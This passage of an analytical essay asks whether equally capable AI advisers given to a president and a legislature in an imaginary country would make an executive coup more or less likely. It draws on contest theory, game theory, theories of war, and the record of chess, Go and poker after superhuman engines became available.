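In the ratio formula, it is never stable for both rivals to spend nothing, because the smallest possible effort would raise one side's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. The difference formula has no such jump. From zero spending on both sides, an extra unit raises a side's chance by m/4, so it isn't worth spending if mV/4 is 1 or less. In Hirshleifer's example, m is 0.04 and the prize V is worth 100, so neither side spends anything and each expects 50.

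Advice that doubles the effect of everyone's spending raises m to 0.08, and peace is no longer stable. If the legislature still spent nothing, the president could spend 22, win 85% of the time and expect a net gain of 63. The legislature has the same incentive. Equal multiplied gains are harmless in the ratio formula, but in the difference formula they may lead two sides that previously had good reason not to fight to start fighting.

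Under the difference formula, one side may also surrender without a fight. Hirshleifer's second example keeps m at 0.04 but makes the prize worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. A president who expects to go to prison after losing might value victory that much more than legislators who could return to private life. The keener side spends about 66, the other side spends nothing, and the keener side wins 93% of the time. Under the ratio formula at r = 1, the same stakes lead to spending of 64 and 16, and the less keen side wins one time in five. A good adviser would tell the legislators to fight under the ratio formula and to give up under the difference formula. That advice would consider only the legislators' own gains and losses, though, and the public may lose far more from a surrender than they do.

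### Waste that falls again

The arms-race result suggests that fiercer competition always wastes more, at least until the prize is gone. Sorokin and Matros found that this isn't true of every contest. They use the formula

P = 1/2 + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy)

where c is the return on the first units of effort, b is how quickly returns diminish, and a is how one side's effort affects the other's. If a is positive, extra effort by the side that is spending more makes the other side's effort less effective, which they call suppression. If a is negative, it makes the other side's effort more effective (empowerment). Tullock's ratio formula is always suppressive, whatever the value of r.

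Political competition could favour either the leading or the trailing side. Newspapers, donors and local power brokers who want favours from the next government will back whoever seems to be ahead, which weakens the trailing side. If they care more about their audience, they gain more from scrutiny and contrast when there is a clear leader, which helps the trailing side.

With b = c = 1, a prize worth 1, and effort that costs half a unit of prize per unit, the rivals together use up 25% of the prize when their efforts do not interact (a = 0). As suppression grows, they spend more to secure a lead, and at a = 2 they use up 50%. Above a = 2, no fixed level of spending is stable, and both sides have to randomise. At a = 4, each side spends nothing half the time and a quarter of the prize the other half, so on average they again use up 25%. This is less than at a = 2, but the outcome now depends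 heavily on which side happened to spend.

This weakens the prediction that equal advice must make a struggle more wasteful. If better advisers let officials and broadcasters see earlier who was winning, suppression would increase, and waste might rise or fall depending on how strong suppression already was. Sorokin and Matros warn that their model is static and reduces a set of institutions to one number, so it cannot show where a real country would fall on the curve.

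### Struggles with many rounds

An executive coup has many rounds. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) study contests in which two rivals fight a series of battles and a rule decides the overall winner. They prove that when each battle follows the ratio formula with r no higher than 1, and the contest can end after a finite number of battles, the rivals' efforts never use up the full value of the prize.

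Their equilibrium formulas give the following results for a best-of-three contest with r = 1 and a prize worth 100. The first battle is even. Its winner has much more to gain from the second battle, because another victory brings the whole prize, while the trailing side would gain only an even third battle. The leader spends 14 on the second battle and the trailing side spends 5, so the leader wins it three times in four and wins the contest 87.5% of the time. The trailing side's expected gain falls from 18 at the start to less than 2. Together, the two sides spend 64 on average, compared with 50 in a single battle.

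Economists call the loser's retreat the discouragement effect. It gets stronger in a tug-of-war, where a side wins by getting a set number of victories ahead. Deng and colleagues show that once the lead is large enough, the leader is almost certain to win even if the finish is still far away, because the other side has stopped trying. They trace this to a property they call exchangeability: the order of past wins and losses does not matter. An early win therefore counts for as long as the contest lasts. Judges with life tenure are a political example, since those appointed in a president's first year can still be serving in the tenth.

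Waste approaches the full value of the prize only if leads are so fragile that each side will almost certainly fall far behind at some point. This can happen in a contest that requires many consecutive wins, or in a tug-of-war that sometimes resets to the start. Elections that could undo earlier gains would work a little like these resets, keeping the legislature in the contest but also making the contest longer and more expensive.

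Equal advice that removes noise could make the first battle matter even more. At r = 2, two equal rivals expect to gain nothing from a deciding third battle, because together they would spend as much as the prize is worth. The loser of the first battle would therefore have no reason to fight the second, since winning it would only lead to that third battle. Both sides would put everything into the first battle, which each would have an even chance of winning. In the imaginary country, if the president and the legislature started level and got identical advice, one early court ruling might settle their struggle.

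## What decides the outcome when both sides play almost perfectly

If equally good advisers remove nearly all of both sides' mistakes, the result depends mostly on what each side had before planning began. Game theory makes this exact for simple contests between two opponents, each of which has a value, the result each side can guarantee itself by playing optimally.

### The value of a game

Suppose the president can seek more power through the courts or through the budget, and the legislature has time to prepare for only one. The table gives the president's chance of success.

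| | Legislature prepares for the courts | Legislature prepares for the budget |
|---|---|---|
| President uses the courts | 30% | 90% |
| President uses the budget | 70% | 50% |

If the president always used the budget, the legislature would prepare for it and the president would succeed half the time. If the legislature always prepared for the courts, the president would use the budget and succeed 70% of the time. Both sides do better by being unpredictable. A president who uses the courts at random one time in four, and the budget otherwise, succeeds 60% of the time whatever the legislature does. The legislature can hold the president to 60% by preparing for the budget or the courts at random with equal probability, so the value of the game is 60%.

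In 1928, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which shows that every game with two sides, directly opposed interests and a finite number of options has such a value, provided the sides can choose at random. The most one side can guarantee itself equals the least the other side can hold it to. The value can still favour one side. In the example, perfect play by both sides leaves the president ahead because the available options favour the president.

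Checkers is a draw when both sides play perfectly. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues reported this result in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), after a project that began in 1989. They worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They then searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached these positions. Their program, playing either colour, can get at least a draw against any opponent.

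Other games favour one side from the start. In Go-Moku, where players try to line up five stones, the first player can always win, so the second player loses to a perfect opponent however well they play. The first player can also always win Hex, but nobody knows how on large boards, so it's possible to know which side has the advantage without knowing how to use it.

A position can also be lost long before anyone notices. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a ten-piece checkers position in which one side can force a win, but only in 279 moves, counting both players' moves. A superhuman adviser might similarly tell a legislature that it had already lost, years before any human politician could see it.

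### A structural lead and random error

Real advisers will make some mistakes, and politics also involves luck. In a simple model, the result is the stronger side's structural lead plus a random error, which is the net effect of both sides' mistakes and luck. The error follows a bell curve centred on zero. The weaker side wins only if the error favours it by more than the lead.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weaker side wins, lead of 1 | Weaker side wins, lead of 0.1 |
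|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 48% |
| 1 | 16% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 42% |

As the error shrinks, a structural lead of 1 goes from a moderate advantage to a near-certain win. A lead of 0.1 still matters little, so better advice lets a structural lead decide the outcome only when that lead is large compared with the remaining error.

Luck that no adviser can remove limits the effect. Suppose a standard deviation of 2 comes from luck, with a standard deviation of 1, and mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 (the squares of independent errors add, and 1 + 3 = 4). With every mistake removed, the luck remains and the weaker side wins 16% of the time. But two factions that consult the same AI may make the same mistakes. If both overestimate how many people will turn out for their rallies, the gap between them may hardly change.

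The lead itself comes from structural resources. In a struggle for control of the state, the main ones are:

| Resource | What it lets a side do | What advice can add |
|---|---|---|
| Armed units | Hold buildings, make arrests, or protect those who resist | Better use of the units, but no soldiers |
| Public office | Appoint, dismiss and give orders | Fuller use of existing powers |
| Legal authority | Give orders that officials treat as binding | Better arguments, but no control over who judges them |
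| Money | Pay for staff, campaigns and computing power | Ways to raise more, usually slowly |
| Information | Know who is loyal and what rivals plan | Better inferences from the facts a side already has |
| Public support | Win votes and call strikes or protests | More persuasive messages, if people hear them |

Political strength has no natural unit, so the model gives the direction of the effect but not the odds for any real faction. It also treats skill only as avoiding errors, which leaves out the clever plans that sometimes let a weaker side win.

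### Why politics may have no single value

Von Neumann's theorem covers two sides with exactly opposed interests. Most countries have more than two factions, and a faction's strength can then be a disadvantage. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies factions that cannot make binding promises. In its model, a ruling coalition must be able to beat everyone outside it, and it must not contain a smaller group that could expel the rest and then hold together.

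In a simple example, three factions have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and any group with more than half the total strength can expel the others. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger partner would then expel the weaker one. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses, so all three stay in power. If a faction with strength 10 is added, it could expel any one or two factions that joined it, so the three smaller ones use their combined strength of 12 to expel it. The strongest faction ends up with nothing, and good advice makes this more likely because every faction can work out what would happen next.

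Factions also share interests. The president and the legislature would both lose from a civil war or a collapsed currency. A strategy that assumes the opponent always wants the worst for you can lead you to reject a compromise that would help both sides.

A game with hidden information can still have a value. Two-player poker has one because both players know the odds of every deal. But nobody knows the odds that a particular general is disloyal, so two advisers could reason perfectly from different starting assumptions and reach different conclusions.

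In a two-sided game of pure conflict, every equilibrium gives the same result. Other games can have several equilibria with different results. When a president's decrees conflict with court rulings, for example, each official may do best to obey whichever they expect their colleagues to obey, so perfect advice is consistent with either outcome. Officers deciding whether to join a coup face a similar problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that some models of war have both peaceful and violent equilibria, but considers them a weak explanation of war unless a theory explains why people end up in the violent one.

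### Why rivals fight when both would gain by settling

If both factions can predict the result of a fight, they should be able to agree on something close to that result and avoid the damage of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) used this puzzle to work out why rational states would go to war. In his example, two parties can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Each would get $30 on average by fighting, after paying the $20, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

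More generally, suppose side A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. Both then prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

p − c_A and p + c_B

This range exists however unequal the sides are, as long as neither likes gambling for its own sake and they can divide the prize. Fearon gave three reasons why rational rivals might fail to agree: each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, they cannot commit to keeping a deal, or they cannot divide the prize. He was writing about states, which have no authority above them to enforce agreements. Factions within a country usually have one, but in a struggle over the courts and the army, they are trying to control that authority.

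### What equal advice does to private information

Rivals may disagree about who would win because they have different information, or because they reason differently from the same information. Fearon suggested that differences in reasoning might matter more. He knew of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness during a crisis as a sign that the rival was militarily stronger than they had thought. If he was right, two excellent advisers would remove a common reason for fighting.

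Rivals with superhuman advisers would still have secrets. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. They could not tell the Russians this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

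Rivals can also agree on each side's chance of winning and still fight, because they may not know how much a fight would cost the other side. Suppose both advisers give the president a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and a fight would cost the president 10, so fighting is worth 50 to the president. A fight would cost the legislature either 5 or 30, and the president considers these equally likely. The legislature would accept a demand for 65 in either case. It would accept a demand for 90 only if its cost was 30, and otherwise it would fight. The larger demand is worth 70 to the president on average, so the president makes it and accepts an even chance of a fight. The legislature can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say so in both cases.

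The president's adviser could calculate the 50% risk exactly and still not know whether this demand would start a fight. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Both factions could give their private information to one trusted AI that reported only the odds, but each would have a reason to give it false figures.

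### Why better forecasts do not create trust

Some wars continue after both sides know each other well. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, fighters usually understand their opponents' abilities and determination. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. More knowledge can also lead to war. By 1939, Britain was increasingly sure that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy Hitler.

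Powell traces many such conflicts to large, rapid shifts in power. A side that will be stronger next year cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength, so its declining rival may prefer to fight now. If fighting destroys a share d of the prize, and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side fights when its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than d/(1 − d). If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, that threshold is 25 percentage points.

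Giving both sides equally good advice could cause such a fall. In the error model, a side that trails by 1 has a 31% chance of winning when the standard deviation is 2, but only a 2% chance when it is 0.5. A faction that foresaw this fall would have a reason to fight before the advisers became that good, even though its rival would get the same advice.

A stronger side can avoid provoking a fight by taking power in small pieces. In a later model of Fearon's that Powell describes, states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. If each piece adds only a little strength, the stronger state can keep making demands just small enough for the other to accept, and they never fight. Powell calculates that only a large jump in strength, such as the gain from a strategic mountain pass, ensures a fight. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump must be about 25 points.

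An executive coup can work much the same way. If the president asks for a few judges at a time instead of all the courts at once, the legislature's adviser may correctly recommend accepting each request, because resisting any one would do the legislature more harm than accepting it. The legislature could then lose most of its power even though it followed excellent advice at every step.

A deal is more reliable if someone can enforce it. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a ruler truly shares power only by giving some of it away, so that the ruler would lose by breaking the deal. The ruler might give a challenger control of the policy agenda or strengthen a third party that can enforce the agreement. Weak institutions make such promises hard to believe, although a deal may still hold if the challengers have coercive power. An adviser could draft a better agreement but couldn't supply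 an independent court to enforce it.

Powell adds that a side may choose to fight a rival it could deter, because deterring it forever would cost more than fighting. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". If having equally good advisers forced both factions to spend more on watching each other, a decisive fight could become more tempting.

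### Stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes, such as the presidency, were a common cause of war, because rivals can usually pay each other, trade concessions on other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A good adviser could suggest many such arrangements.

Powell argued that fighting over indivisible stakes is really a commitment problem. If one side would win a fight 60% of the time, both would do better with a lottery at the same odds, since it would avoid the damage of fighting. But whoever lost the lottery could still start the fight, so the factions need a way to make the loser accept the result.

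### The terms of a settlement

Factions with reliable forecasts would probably be less likely to fight because they misjudged each other's strength, but the terms of their settlements would depend on who would have won a fight. In Fearon's model, a side that can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand asks for so much that its rival is barely better off accepting than fighting, and so keeps everything both sides save by not fighting. A president who can act by decree may often be in this position.

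Suppose the president leads by 1, the prize is worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. With a standard deviation of 2, the president would win 69% of the time, and both sides would prefer any settlement that gave the president between 59 and 79 to a fight. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the president would win 98% of the time. The legislature would then let the president take everything without violence, because its 2% chance of winning would be worth less than what it would lose by fighting.

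### Incumbents as defenders and as plotters

When structural advantages decide the outcome, the incumbent usually benefits, because holding office tends to bring command of the armed forces, control of the budget, reports from the security services and officials who are used to obeying. This protects the lawful order against plotters outside the government. If a group of colonels trails the government by 1, reducing the standard deviation of the outcome from 2 to 0.5 cuts their chance of success from 31% to 2%.

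In an executive coup, the plotter is the incumbent president. If the president leads the legislature by 1, the same improvement in advice raises the president's chance of success from 69% to 98%. Equal advice could therefore reduce a country's risk from military coups while increasing its risk from executive coups.

But incumbents do not always lead. If a president has lost the courts, the regional governments and most of the voters, fewer errors would help the legislature. Elections and term limits also take the office away on a known date, along with most of its resources. A president who expects to lose office is in the same position as Powell's declining state, with a reason to act while still strong. A better forecast of the election result would make that reason clearer.

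## What happened in chess, Go and poker once everyone had a superhuman engine

Programs that play chess, Go and poker better than any human have been cheap or free for years, and rival players train with much the same ones. These games are therefore a natural experiment in equal superhuman advice, and nearly every move is recorded. Most tournaments let players consult a program only before the game, so the results mainly reflect what people learn from a better adviser. Correspondence chess players may use programs throughout a game, which is closer to the situation of the president and the legislature.

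### What Go professionals learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Other players could study AlphaGo's moves but could not run the program. In 2017 they could run two free programs instead, Leela, released in February, and the open-source Leela Zero, released in October.

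Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used the superhuman program KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that Go professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move's estimated chance of winning with that of the program's choice. The quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Players also left familiar sequences of moves earlier. Before AlphaGo, the moves that departed from familiar sequences scored 0.61 points worse on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards, the gap was only 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved.

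Memorising the program's moves cannot explain all of the improvement. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, yet players also improved between moves 21 and 50.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) looks more closely at when Go players improved, using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. An average move gave up about 3.5 percentage points of winning chance compared with the program's choice. This gap barely changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, then fell clearly once Leela Zero was available. Players could now use a program to evaluate any position and see its reply to any move, whereas with AlphaGo they had seen only the moves it played. Professionals doing military service, who could not train with the programs,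 did not improve.

The timing doesn't prove that people learn more when they can question an engine, because Leela Zero also gave professionals a superhuman opponent to practise against. If they do, and the same holds in politics, a legislature that receives only recommendations may learn much less than a president whose staff can question the adviser.

The improvement was mostly in the opening. Shin, Kim and Kim saw no clear change between moves 51 and 140, where fights between groups of stones make the best move harder to find. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, 2026) measured how strongly the fate of each part of the board depended on the others in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Modern players leave more of these connected fights unresolved, which brings their games closer to those of engines. But in evenly balanced positions,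 their errors still become steadily more common through the late middle game, while the engines' errors stay rare. The trend towards complexity began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, so superhuman programs can't be the only cause.

### Who gained most

Go professionals at every level improved, and the weaker ones improved slightly more. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals between 2015 and 2019, concentrating on the first 30 moves of each game. Before Leela's release, each of these moves lowered a player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. After the release, this average loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%. Players also made about a third fewer big errors, meaning moves that lowered their chance of winning by ten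 points or more.

The top tenth of players reduced their losses by up to 44.8%, and the bottom fifth by up to 49.3%. Even equal percentage cuts would have narrowed the gap between them. If a weak professional gave up 3 points per move and a strong one gave up 2, cuts of those sizes would reduce their losses to about 1.5 and 1.1, and the difference between them would fall from 1 point to 0.4.

Players who were under 27 when Leela came out improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. Their share of wins against older opponents rose from 53.1% to 58.5%, although a comparison that allowed for other differences put the gain at 2.4 percentage points. Ordinary ageing in the older group may explain some of this, but the two groups' moves had not been diverging before Leela, so ageing is unlikely to explain all of it. Choi and colleagues had no data on who used the programs, but they found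 that players in China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was high, improved more than players in Japan, where it was low. Gains therefore differed by age and country even though the programs were free everywhere.

Professional shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, shows a similar pattern. Yamamura and Hayashi (2022), in *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity*, compared games from 2013 to 2019, when AI spread among the professionals, with earlier games going back to 1968. They used the age at which a player turned professional as a rough measure of talent. In the AI period, talent made less difference between players of the same age, but results declined faster with age, especially for the most talented players. Other things also changed over those fifty years, so AI may not account for all of the difference.

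A program has to be better than its user to teach much. Choi and colleagues describe earlier research by Gaessler and Piezunka, which found that the chess computers of the 1970s to 1990s helped only players weaker than the machines. Those computers narrowed the gap between players because weaker players improved and the best did not. The Go programs were far stronger than any human, so the best players improved too.

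### Draws between the best chess players

Go is unlikely to show whether equal advice protects the status quo, because almost every game has a winner. Draws are also very rare in shogi. Yamamura and Hayashi report that 0.7% of professional shogi games from 1968 to 2019 were drawn, compared with 53.4% of chess games from 1970 to 2017. In chess, two players who make few mistakes can usually draw.

*Sonas: what exactly is the problem?* (Sonas, 2011) found that chess players draw more often when they are closer in strength, and also when both are stronger. *How data analysis has changed the NBA and top-level chess* (Lorenz, 2024) reports that about 57% of games between members of the world's top 100 were draws in 1990, and almost 65% in 2019. Openings in these games also became less varied. In 1990 it took the 57 most common openings to make up half of the games, but in 2019 the 30 most common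 made up more than half. Lorenz thinks players with the black pieces now choose less risky openings.

It is hard to say how much of the rise in draws engines caused. Sonas found that the draw rate among the world's top ten rose from about 50% to 60% between 1925 and 1960, without any help from computers. It then fell to nearly 50% from the mid-1980s, so 1990 is a low starting point for measuring the later rise. By 2011 it was about 70%. *Is Classical Chess Dead From Draws?* (SmarterChess, 2018) counted 2,096 games in which both players were rated at least 2750, a level very few people ever reach. The draw rate in these games still rose between 2008 and 2018, even after allowing for differences in rating.

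All twelve slow games of the 2018 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana were draws. According to DW's *A dozen draws, all square in chess championship* (2018), Carlsen offered a draw in the last one although he seemed to have the better position and had much more time left. He then won the title in faster tie-break games, which give players less time to avoid mistakes. According to The Spectator (2022), 75% of the 20 games in the first championship match, in 1886, had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches.

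### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. The correspondence chess organisation CCLA publishes the results of every world championship final.

| Final | Years | Games | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 43.3% |
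| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 54.4% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 67.6% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 74.3% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 88.2% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 87.5% |

Evenly matched players now beat each other even more rarely than the last figure suggests. According to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a count posted on a chess.com forum, one entrant lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, 116 (97%) were draws. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the draw rate at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments.

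In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd final. He took the title on a tie-break with two wins and fourteen draws, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. As recently as 2017, he could still win by finding strong moves that engines had missed. He thinks the latest engines, which use neural networks, have made this nearly impossible, and that the main hope left is to exploit small advantages through very long manoeuvres. He tried this in one game of the final and believed he was on course to win. But he needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules of chess allow a draw after 50, so the game was drawn.

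White moves first, which gives it a small advantage. Across the first ten finals, White won 38% of the games and Black won 25%. Across the last ten, White won 12% and Black 5%. White still had the advantage, and its share of the games that had a winner rose from 60% to 72%, but far fewer games had one.

### How organisers get decisive games

Top engines playing each other draw even more often than top humans. To reduce draws, the Top Chess Engine Championship starts its games from openings chosen to favour one side, and each engine plays both sides of the opening. Correspondence players have begun to copy this. In *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), an online forum thread, a player in one such tournament guessed before the results were in that 99% of its games would have a winner. This suggests how much players think the starting position matters when both sides play almost perfectly.

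The model of a structural lead plus random error gives different results if a game is a draw unless one side finishes at least 1.5 units ahead. If the sides start level, 45% of games have a winner when the standard deviation of the error is 2, but only 0.3% do when it is 0.5. If one side starts 3 units ahead, it wins 77% of games with the larger error and 99.9% with the smaller one. Better play by both sides therefore leads to more draws in level contests and more wins for the leading side in lopsided ones. A small lead, like White's, has little effect because it is well short of the margin needed to win.

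Organisers can also make small leads count by changing the scoring. Nickel describes a tournament of 78 correspondence games that began in November 2025 to test a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win scores 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material scores 3–1, and an equal draw scores 2–2. Rutar expects the system to increase the advantage of moving first considerably.

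Other organisers make preparation less useful by holding freestyle chess events, in which the players' back-row pieces start in a random order, so neither side can rely on openings worked out at home with an engine. FIDE, the international chess federation, had already held world championships in this form under the name Fischer Random, and in 2026 it recognised the first one under the freestyle name. Carlsen beat Caruana 2.5 to 1.5, winning the decisive third game from a completely lost position. Unfamiliar starting positions leave more room for human error, but they would not if players could consult an engine during the game.

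### Poker, where chance stays

Poker players hide their cards, and even perfect players win or lose depending on the cards they are dealt. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their program played so close to perfectly that nobody could expect to beat it by a meaningful amount in a lifetime of play. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em without fixed bet sizes.

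Professional poker players now train with solvers, programs that calculate near-optimal strategies for particular situations. Online poker sites generally forbid using them during a hand. A near-optimal strategy protects a player from exploitation, but most of a professional's profit comes from opponents' mistakes. As more opponents study with solvers, those mistakes should become rarer and professionals' edges should shrink. Many professionals say this has happened. It is hard to tell from their win rates whether solvers are the cause, because games also get harder when weak players lose their money and leave.

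Poker players measure winnings in multiples of the big blind, a compulsory bet that sets the stakes. A professional who wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 100 due to luck, has a 69% chance of being ahead after 10,000 hands. If better-prepared opponents cut the average to 1 big blind, the chance drops to 54%. After a million hands, the professional would almost certainly be ahead with the higher average and would have an 84% chance with the lower one.

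A smaller edge in poker can still earn money over a long career, but it has little effect on a short session. A military coup is more like a short session, since the plotters usually get one attempt. If two factions started with similar resources and equal advice left them almost equally skilled, luck would decide more of the outcome.

### From games to politics

Correspondence chess supports the idea that rivals with equal advice can prevent each other from winning. When evenly matched players use strong engines throughout, almost every game is drawn. In politics, a draw would mean that neither faction could defeat the other and existing limits on power stayed in place. That would be good for the legislature in the imaginary country, which wants to keep those limits.

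But a political contest can end in a draw only if its rules allow one. An election or a vote to remove the president has a winner, as a game of Go does. After a draw, chess players also start the next game with a full set of pieces, whereas a president who wins control of one court and is then blocked usually keeps that court.

Chess players also start with equal forces, apart from White's first move. A president who commands the army and nominates the judges is more like a player who starts from the better side of an unbalanced opening, and who is more certain to win when both sides play excellently.

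The rules of chess are the same for both players, and neither can change them during a game. Edwards could not ask for a few more moves to complete his plan. A president, however, might persuade a friendly court to extend a deadline or a term of office, and an adviser could help find the legal argument. The legislature would then need a way to enforce the original rule.

Chess players also take turns, have equal time to think, and can see the whole board, whereas the president and the legislature don't have to wait for each other to move and can hide what they are doing. These differences make the near-total draw rate in correspondence chess a poor guide to politics, even if both factions had advisers as good at politics as engines are at chess.

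## Whether equal advice takes away the weaker side's cleverness

A side with fewer resources can win through better planning or luck, and equal advice affects the two differently. The model that adds random error to a structural lead can show this difference if it includes skill as a separate lead.

Suppose the president's faction has a structural lead of 1, the better planning of the legislature's leaders is worth 1.5, and luck has a standard deviation of 1. The legislature is ahead by 0.5 overall and wins 69% of the time. If both sides follow the same superhuman adviser, the legislature loses its planning lead but the president keeps the structural one, so the legislature wins only 16% of the time.

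The weaker side owes that 16% chance entirely to luck. When it was the better planner, luck lowered its chance of winning, and halving the standard deviation would have raised that chance from 69% to 84%. Once skill is equal, the same change cuts its chance from 16% to 2%. Unpredictability therefore helps an underdog unless it plans better than its opponent.

An adviser available to both sides would probably bring them close to its own level of planning, because a faction that follows a superhuman plan gets the same plan whether its own strategists are brilliant or mediocre. If the adviser instead made both sides better planners by the same amount, the legislature would keep its planning lead of 1.5 and its 69% chance of winning. The legislature becomes the underdog once the adviser removes more than a third of that lead.

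But the stronger side often has the better planners. States have general staffs, government lawyers and research departments, while a small party or rebel group may have only a few volunteers. In that case, equal advice helps the weaker side. In the table, the structural lead and the standard deviation are both still 1.

| Who plans better without the adviser | Weaker side wins without it | Weaker side wins with it |
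|---|---|---|
| Weaker side, by 1.5 | 69% | 16% |
| Weaker side, by 0.5 | 31% | 16% |
| Neither | 16% | 16% |
| Stronger side, by 0.5 | 7% | 16% |
| Stronger side, by 1.5 | 0.6% | 16% |

How equal advice affects underdogs depends on whether those who win usually do so by being cleverer than their opponents. The best-known evidence comes from wars.

### Wars between very unequal sides

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, compared 197 wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was much stronger. He measured strength by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because powerful states have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the stronger side's figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had 19 million people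 and 256,000 troops, so the American figure was about 50 times as large even after halving.

He then classified each side's way of fighting by its target. A direct approach aims at the enemy's ability to fight, mainly its armed forces, while an indirect approach aims at its will to fight. For a weak defender, the indirect approach is guerrilla warfare, which avoids pitched battles and uses up the attacker's soldiers, supplies and time. For a strong attacker, it is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by attacking civilians.

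The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides took the same kind of approach, but the weak side won 63% of those in which their approaches differed. Arreguín-Toft explains this by how long the wars last. If the approaches match, nothing shields the weak side from its opponent's greater power. If they differ, the war drags on (4.9 years on average, against 2.7), and a strong side that promised its people a quick victory comes under pressure to give up. The pattern held even when the weak side had no outside support.

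The list of wars at the end of the article suggests a more modest conclusion about clever underdogs than these percentages do. It gives both sides' approaches and the outcome for 169 wars. The approaches differed in only 22 of them, about one in eight, and the weak side won 14 of those, where the theory says it has an advantage. It also won about a quarter of the 147 wars in which the approaches matched. That is more than twice as many wins, so most of its successes came without the advantage that the theory describes.

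Many weak sides might therefore have gained from better advice, but the strong side's adviser would recommend matching the weak side's approach. If the approaches caused the results and both sides could switch freely, each would have to choose unpredictably, and the strong side would win about 56% of the time. In the 169 wars it won a little over 70% of the time, so by this rough calculation, perfect planning on both sides would have helped the weak.

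### Why weak sides won more often over time

In Arreguín-Toft's article, the share of wars in which the two sides used different approaches rises over time. In his later book of the same name, the strong side's share of victories falls in every half-century.

| Period | Wars with different approaches | Strong side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 5.9% | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 10.1% | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 16.1% | 65.1% |
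| 1950 to the late 1990s | 22.2% | 48.8% |

He argues that imitation made differing approaches more common. After the Second World War, the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union built armies for fast mechanised battles against one another. Rebels in Algeria, Cuba and Malaya copied the long guerrilla war that Mao Zedong had fought in China.

The strong sides could study Mao too. An English translation of his book on guerrilla warfare came out in New York in 1961, four years before American combat troops went to Vietnam. Both sides had the same strategic knowledge, but it was worth more to the side that could act on it. A rebel movement starting from nothing could organise itself around Mao's ideas, whereas the American army already had its equipment and training and faced a more dangerous enemy in Europe.

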